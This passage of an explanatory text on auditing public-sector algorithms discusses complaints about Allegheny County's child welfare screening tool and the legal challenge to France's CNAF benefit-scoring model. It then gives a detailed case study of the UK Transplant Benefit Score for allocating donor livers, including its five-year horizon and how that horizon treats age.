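A complaint to a regulator costs little, and the regulator may be able to demand records that a claimant could never get. But the regulator decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Public audit offices can also demand records, though they generally cannot order changes. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet basic requirements.

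The Associated Press's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reports that several people made disability-related complaints about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to the US Justice Department in autumn 2022. At various times, the tool had used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and data on a federal benefit for disabled people. Disability law restricts public bodies from using criteria that tend to screen out disabled people.

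One complaint came from the lawyer for a couple whose baby the county had taken into care. The mother has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and the father has lasting effects from a stroke. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the lawyer says a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. They were contesting a result in family court, where they wanted their daughter back, and contesting a rule through their complaint to the Justice Department.

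The ACLU's audit, published in 2023, supplied much of the evidence needed for the complaint about the rule. The county had said that disability data was "predictive of the outcomes", but the audit found that behavioural health records could add up to three points to a score while barely improving accuracy, which suggests that the county did not need them. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, offered a different defence, telling ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. That shows that using this information is common, which may reassure a court, but it does not show that the tool needs those records.

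The audit could not show how the records had affected this family. Without the couple's score, nobody could tell whether a diagnosis had moved them past the cut-off of 18. An ACLU lawyer told ABA Journal that the organisation knew of no agency that gives investigated parents their score.

The couple's lawyer says the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have published an outcome. Nearly two years after the removal, the couple still had only limited visits with their daughter. The county told the Associated Press that it had sometimes removed disability-related data when updating the tool, but did not link this to the complaints. As far as the public record shows, the complaints did not change the value judgement or the procedure.

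### The case against the French family benefits agency

In France, organisations have contested a rule directly, without waiting for a claimant with a suitable case. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a model to choose which recipients to check for overpayments. People can be overpaid because of honest mistakes, and those with irregular incomes have more chances to make them. Inspectors using a model that predicts overpayments accurately may therefore check mostly poor households.

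The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions and published its analysis in 2023. It found that low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged area raised a person's score. CNAF refused to release the version then in use. In October 2024, 15 organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) relies on data protection law, including Article 22, and on discrimination law. The group's later reply argues that targeting single parents, most of whom are women, directly discriminates on the basis of sex.

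The strongest evidence was an internal CNAF study from 2025, which the claimants say recognised the model's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that they obtained the study and gave it to the court in December 2025. CNAF began using a new version of the model in January 2026 and published the code on 15 January. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret.

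CNAF presents the new version as more transparent, has adopted a charter on algorithms and AI, and says its ethics committee includes associations of benefit recipients. These changes are procedural, and the claimants do not accept that the replacement solved the problem, because the internal study covered both the old and new models. Outsiders can now use the published code to test whether it did, for example by changing only whether a parent lives alone and seeing whether the score changes.

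By January 2026 the coalition had grown to 25 organisations. It wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU. La Quadrature du Net expected the written phase to close at the end of that month, with a public hearing in the spring. No ruling appears to have been reported since. The Conseil d'État can order changes to an entire service when associations sue. It did so in May over the state's online platform for foreign residents, as its *Public services* describes, but that case was about access to a website and did not require the court to judge what a model should count.

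### What makes a finding usable

An auditor can make any of these routes easier by writing findings that a lawyer or regulator can use. Such a finding identifies a choice, a feasible alternative, a measured effect and someone responsible for the decision. For example, instead of reporting that "the model is biased against group B", which is hard to act on, the auditor of the home-visit county could report that the contractor's Model 2, with the same 800 visits, would find 10 more people in need in group B and 12 fewer in group A, and that the county's elected board can order the switch.

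The people affected should also be identifiable. The auditor can't publish their names, but can keep a secure list of the residents who would gain or lose a visit under the alternative, so that one of them can show a court that the choice affected them personally. Net figures are not enough, because far more than 22 people may change places. The list should include those who would lose a visit, since the county will mention them.

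Loomis's challenge lacked most of this. He could name the choice to use gender, but nobody in the case had compared his score with the one a version without gender would have given him. The Allegheny finding was much stronger, but it lacked the family's own score. Agencies that store their scores could fix that cheaply by giving people theirs on request.

### Secrecy, replacement and the human decision-maker

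Agencies and vendors often cite trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how a model works in a case. Courts are becoming less willing to accept that claim as enough on its own. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court held that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the regulator or judge, who then decides how much to disclose. In 2021 a US judge ordered COMPAS's developer to give data about the tool, under a confidentiality order, to an expert working for prisoners seeking parole. An auditor can help by requesting only the information needed to settle the point. For example, an expert testing whether gender raised someone's score needs two scores rather than the source code.

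Secrecy can also count against the agency. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting possible welfare fraud, largely because outsiders could not check how it worked. The claimants won without learning which value judgements the system contained.

A second problem is that litigation is slower than software updates. CNAF replaced its model 15 months after the claimants went to court. La Quadrature du Net (2026) recounts that on 28 January 2026 it had to ask the agency for the code of the previous version, which was in use when CNAF made the disputed decision. The claimants also added a fallback argument that the decision had become unlawful after CNAF made it. An auditor who expects a dispute should ask the agency at the start to preserve the model, data and scores. The auditor can also describe the finding as a choice that may carry over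 to later versions, such as "counts single parenthood as a sign of risk", and rerun the test on each new version.

The defence that a human makes the final decision is the hardest to assess on paper. Allegheny's officials told Associated Press that hotline workers can always override the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein called it "advisory only". That is a good defence in some places. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, rarely changed a decision because of a score, so a family there would struggle to show that the score harmed them. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the German court found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

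Allegheny falls between the two, since supervisors overruled nearly one in four investigations that the tool made mandatory by default. Nobody has established whether following a score three times out of four would count as drawing strongly on it under EU law. An auditor can at least use the agency's logs to measure what staff did, instead of arguing about what they are allowed to do. If the final decisions show the same disparity as the scores, the agency will have to defend it whether a person or the model caused it.

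## A full example: the UK score for allocating donor livers

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined who in the UK gets the first offer of many donated livers. For each liver, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, calculates a new score for every patient on the national list whose blood group and weight suit the donor. The liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score. The organisation has published the score's aim, methods and results, so an outsider can carry out most steps of an audit without special access.

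### The choice of aim

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients, mainly by how urgently they needed a transplant. In November 2013, a working group set out to find a better rule, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

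British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains the three aims under consideration. *Need* puts the sickest patients first. *Utility* favours those who will live longest after a transplant, and *benefit* favours those who will gain the most days of life from it. Three invented patients show how far apart these aims can be:

| | Expected days alive without a transplant | Expected days alive with one | Gain |
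|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Patient 2 | 1,200 | 1,750 | 550 |
| Patient 3 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

If the liver were allocated by need, it would go to Patient 1; by utility, to Patient 2; and by benefit, to Patient 3. In November 2014 the working group recommended allocating by benefit.

The group was told to count deaths and days of survival, so it had no reason to consider pain, or whether a patient can still work. The scheme also ignores how long most patients have waited. British Liver Trust says this is because research shows that waiting time doesn't help to meet any of the three aims. That is a sound reason only if you accept that no other aims matter. A patient might think that three years of waiting should count in itself, which would be a fourth aim.

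### Which livers the score allocates

The score is used for only some donor livers. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the centre in whose zone the donor died, and doctors there choose the patient. Livers from brain-dead donors go first to emergencies and a few other priority groups. A computer then makes a random draw for each remaining liver. Nine times in ten, it offers the liver to the patients whom the score ranks. Otherwise it offers the liver to people with "variant syndromes", for whom the score is unsuitable, and ranks them by waiting time. The one-in-ten share matches their share of new registrations. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* gave the share in 2018 as about three in every 100.

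The score determined who received the liver in about half of UK transplants from brain-dead donors, and just over a third of those from all deceased donors, in the scheme's first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of Covid. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, lists 2,389 transplants in which surgeons had accepted the liver for a patient named by the score, out of 4,924 from brain-dead donors and 6,623 from all deceased donors. Surgeons can decline an offer, and some livers went through as many as 18 named offers.

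### Two predictions and a subtraction

The score is the difference between two predictions:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Five years is 1,826 days, so neither prediction can exceed that.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, describes the models behind the two predictions. Both are Cox models, in which each fact about a patient multiplies the risk of dying at any moment by a factor called a hazard ratio. The original waiting-list model used 4,827 registrations and the original transplant model used 3,484 operations, all from 2006 to 2012. Both models have separate versions for patients with liver cancer. The current score uses up to 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.

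The target variables differ slightly from "survival". The waiting-list model counts removal from the list because of worsening health as a death. The transplant model measures the time until the patient dies or the new liver fails, whichever comes first, so someone whose first transplant fails after a year but who lives another 20 years with a second is counted as surviving for one year. This is defensible, because the second transplant uses another liver, but a patient would not guess it from the word "survival". The British Liver Trust's explanation doesn't make clear exactly what the score measures either. It describes benefit as extra days of life in one place and as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years in another. Under the second definition, it would make no difference whether someone without a transplant died next week or in four years.

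Predicting survival without a transplant is hard because so many patients get one. In the years the data come from, centres mostly chose the sickest patients, who then left the waiting-list records just as their risk of death was rising. Without a correction, the patients who remained would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians therefore gave more weight to patients who stayed on the list when similar patients had left it. If three out of four similar patients had received a transplant, the fourth would count four times. This method is standard, but it made the estimates imprecise.

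Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little information about the last three years of the prediction. For the update, the working group looked at other registries and drew what it considered a clinically realistic survival curve.

Predicting survival after a transplant is no easier. Given two patients, the updated models correctly pick the one who will survive longer only about 60% of the time. The "utility" half of the score therefore barely distinguishes between patients, and the ranking depends mostly on the prediction about waiting.

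### Settings that looked technical

Patients' risk of dying on the list varied from year to year, so the original model included the year of registration. The designers had to assign new patients the risk of one of these years, and chose the earliest in the data. For patients without cancer, this was 2006, which had the highest estimated risk of the seven years, about five times that of 2009. For cancer patients, it was 2009, when the estimated risk was roughly half that of 2010 and well under half that of 2011.

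These estimates are rough, especially for cancer. Taken at face value, they suggest that the choice of baseline year made patients without cancer look as if they were waiting in their worst year, and cancer patients as if they were waiting in one of their better years. That would have raised the scores of patients without cancer relative to those of cancer patients. The committee monitoring the scheme later raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting. The baseline year may be only part of the explanation, but somebody could have tested its effect before launch by changing the year and ranking the same patients again.

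The working group ran that test for the update. Six doctors and two statisticians compared 14 simulations, using 1,194 real registrations and 559 real donors from the scheme's first full financial year. They judged each version by deaths and removals, total years of life, and how often a cancer patient came top of the list. The third measure required the group to have some view of cancer patients' fair share, because no medical fact determines how often they should come top.

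The simulations also used the score's own models to estimate outcomes that nobody could observe, such as how long a patient who had actually received a transplant would have lived without it. This makes agreement between a simulation and the score weaker evidence than it seems.

The updated score came into use in October 2022. In the new waiting-list model for patients without cancer, being in hospital had a hazard ratio of 0.55. Taken literally, this meant that patients ill enough to be in hospital had about half the risk of dying that similar patients at home had, so the model would lower their priority. This factor had passed the group's test of statistical significance. In May 2023, after the monitoring committee and another group discussed the problem, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of hospital stays to zero.

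### How a five-year limit became a judgement about age

In 2024 researchers published a study of how the score treats age, using the records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit since 2002. They had complete records for 1,808 people ill enough to join the waiting list, and added synthetic data to represent a wider range of patients. They compared the medians for two age groups:

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
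|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, from blood tests) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The older patients' disease was no more severe than the younger patients', but their scores were nearly twice as high. Some could reach a score likely to bring an offer with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list (a UKELD below 49), whereas many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European systems in the comparison did not favour older patients.

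Nearly all of the gap comes from the second row. The figures in the third row are almost equal because both are close to the 1,826-day ceiling. A 30-year-old may well live for decades after a transplant and a 65-year-old probably won't, but the score counts only the first five years, which amounts to giving later years a welfare weight of zero.

**A hypothetical with a longer horizon.** Suppose an older and a younger patient would each average 1,600 days of life in the first five years after a transplant, and 260 and 860 days without one. Suppose also that 80% of such patients are still alive five years after a transplant, and that the older survivors then live exactly eight more years and the younger ones 25. Nobody survives beyond five years without a transplant. These later figures are invented, and the gains are in days:

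| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,340 | 740 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| 15 | 3,676 | 3,660 |
| 20 | 3,676 | 5,120 |
| 30 | 3,676 | 8,040 |

With a five-year limit, the older patient comes first by a wide margin, but with no limit the younger patient gains more than twice as much as the older one. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order, because the survivors in both cases live through the extra five years. The order changes only after about 15 years. A limit that long would have to rely on survival data from people who had transplants in the early 2000s or earlier, and it would put most people over 60 near the back of the queue because of their age.

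The designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups. Even so, the limit determines whose later years count.

The dispute is also about evidence. Older patients may really die sooner while waiting than younger patients with the same blood results. Waiting-list death rates became similar across age groups after the scheme began, which fits that explanation. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate, and the predictions are hard for outsiders to check from the methods paper. For patients without cancer, the paper reports the effect of age as a hazard ratio of 0.87 for each year and 1.00 for the square of age. Values of 1.001 and 1.002 would both round to that 1.00. Assuming that the model uses age in years,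 1.001 would give a 60-year-old less than a quarter of a 30-year-old's risk, while 1.002 would give the 60-year-old more than three times the 30-year-old's risk.

If the difference in risk is real, no scheme can treat the two groups equally in every way. Suppose that each month 4% of older patients and 2% of younger ones with the same blood results die waiting. If everyone waits six months, about 22% of the older patients and 11% of the younger ones will die. Reducing the older patients' deaths to 11% would mean cutting their wait to three months. Defenders of the score tend to look at deaths and critics at waiting times, much as the two sides in the COMPAS dispute looked at different error rates.

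### The evidence in the score's favour

The main defence is that fewer people died. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocation by need, utility and benefit on patients whose data had not been used to fit the models. Allocation by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life. They then compared real patients before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after joining the list rose, and both differences were statistically significant. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

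These are the results the scheme was meant to achieve, and critics have to account for them. But several of the researchers helped to design or run the scheme. More importantly, the UK started sharing livers nationally on the same day that it started using the score, so comparing results before and after that date cannot separate the effects of the two changes. National sharing with a simpler score might have saved as many lives.

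Later results are more mixed. According to the October 2025 review, 6% to 12% of adult non-emergency patients under the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% in the three years before it. Of those who joined in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year, near the bottom of the scheme's range of 59% to 74%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

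The supply of livers may explain some of this. In a letter to a coroner, NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that the pool of potential donors was 18% smaller than before the pandemic, and that the share of families who consent had fallen from 68% to 59%. The score also covers a shrinking part of the supply, because a growing proportion of donors are people whose hearts have stopped.

Going back to allocating livers by need would have both advantages and drawbacks. The British Liver Trust says this approach is easy to understand, most countries use it, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards, and some people would not consider that the best use of a scarce liver. A need score based only on blood results would also lose whatever real information age gives about the risk of dying. In the hypothetical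 above, it would lead to twice as many deaths among older patients as among younger ones.

### The patients' objections and the review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, with [a patient survey in March 2025](British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025)) and online focus groups.

Seven patient organisations replied jointly to the review in April 2025, and 103 people signed their statement within a week. They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but complained that the score takes no account of how people live while they wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another had an itch so severe that they could hardly sleep.

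The organisations asked for quality of life to count, for the weight on age to be reviewed, and for more emphasis on years of life beyond the first five. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and the public to be able to see how much each factor matters. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients have always waited longer, even before the score existed, so the score cannot be the whole cause of their longer waits.

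NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September, one for charities and one for patients, families and the public. Six days later, the charity PSC Support published its response to the draft. Its members have primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended:

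- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical facts as well as blood results
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority
- a public tool for calculating scores.

The first recommendation would reverse the choice made in 2014. It is also the hardest to carry out because there are few validated ways to measure quality of life in these patients, as acknowledged in the draft. The second could mean removing age altogether, limiting its effect, or keeping it but counting more years after a transplant, and each option would put different people at the top of the list. An appeals process would help patients with unusual symptoms but move others down the list.

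PSC Support backed these recommendations but objected to the slow pace of change. It said that some adjustments the scheme's advisers had agreed were still pending after more than five years, which it called "deeply concerning". In the meantime, it wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used these livers to help patients who were left waiting under the score.

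### Who decides, and what remains to be decided

The Liver Advisory Group developed the policy, but its role is advisory. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote to each transplant centre and one to a representative for children, but none to adult patients. The organisation has since recruited patient partners for its advisory groups and requires them to attend for a meeting to be valid. Its medical director and senior management team make the final decision on the review's recommendations.

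The medical director announced the end of the review that winter. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, thanked Doug Thorburn and the review committee, and named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the next phase, implementation. Thorburn had chaired the advisory group and was one of the researchers who reported the scheme's success. Rowe had worked on the 2021 update and on the Edinburgh study that criticised the score's treatment of age. Thorburn and Rowe know the score well, but a small circle of people builds, defends, criticises and reviews it, which is a good reason to publish the review in full.

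As of early December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have published the final review, a replacement score or a date for one. Donor livers are therefore still allocated to patients using a score that its reviewers reportedly want to replace.

Better evidence could settle some of the argument during the redesign. Statisticians could use registrations since 2018 to check whether older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, and publish the age effect to enough decimal places for others to reproduce it. They could also rank the current list under each proposed score and report which patients would move up or down and how many would probably die. They cannot use the registry to determine whether a young patient's twentieth year after a transplant should count, or how much extra risk of death for one patient is acceptable to spare another patient two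 years of unbearable itching. The medical director and senior managers will have to answer those questions and give patients their reasons.
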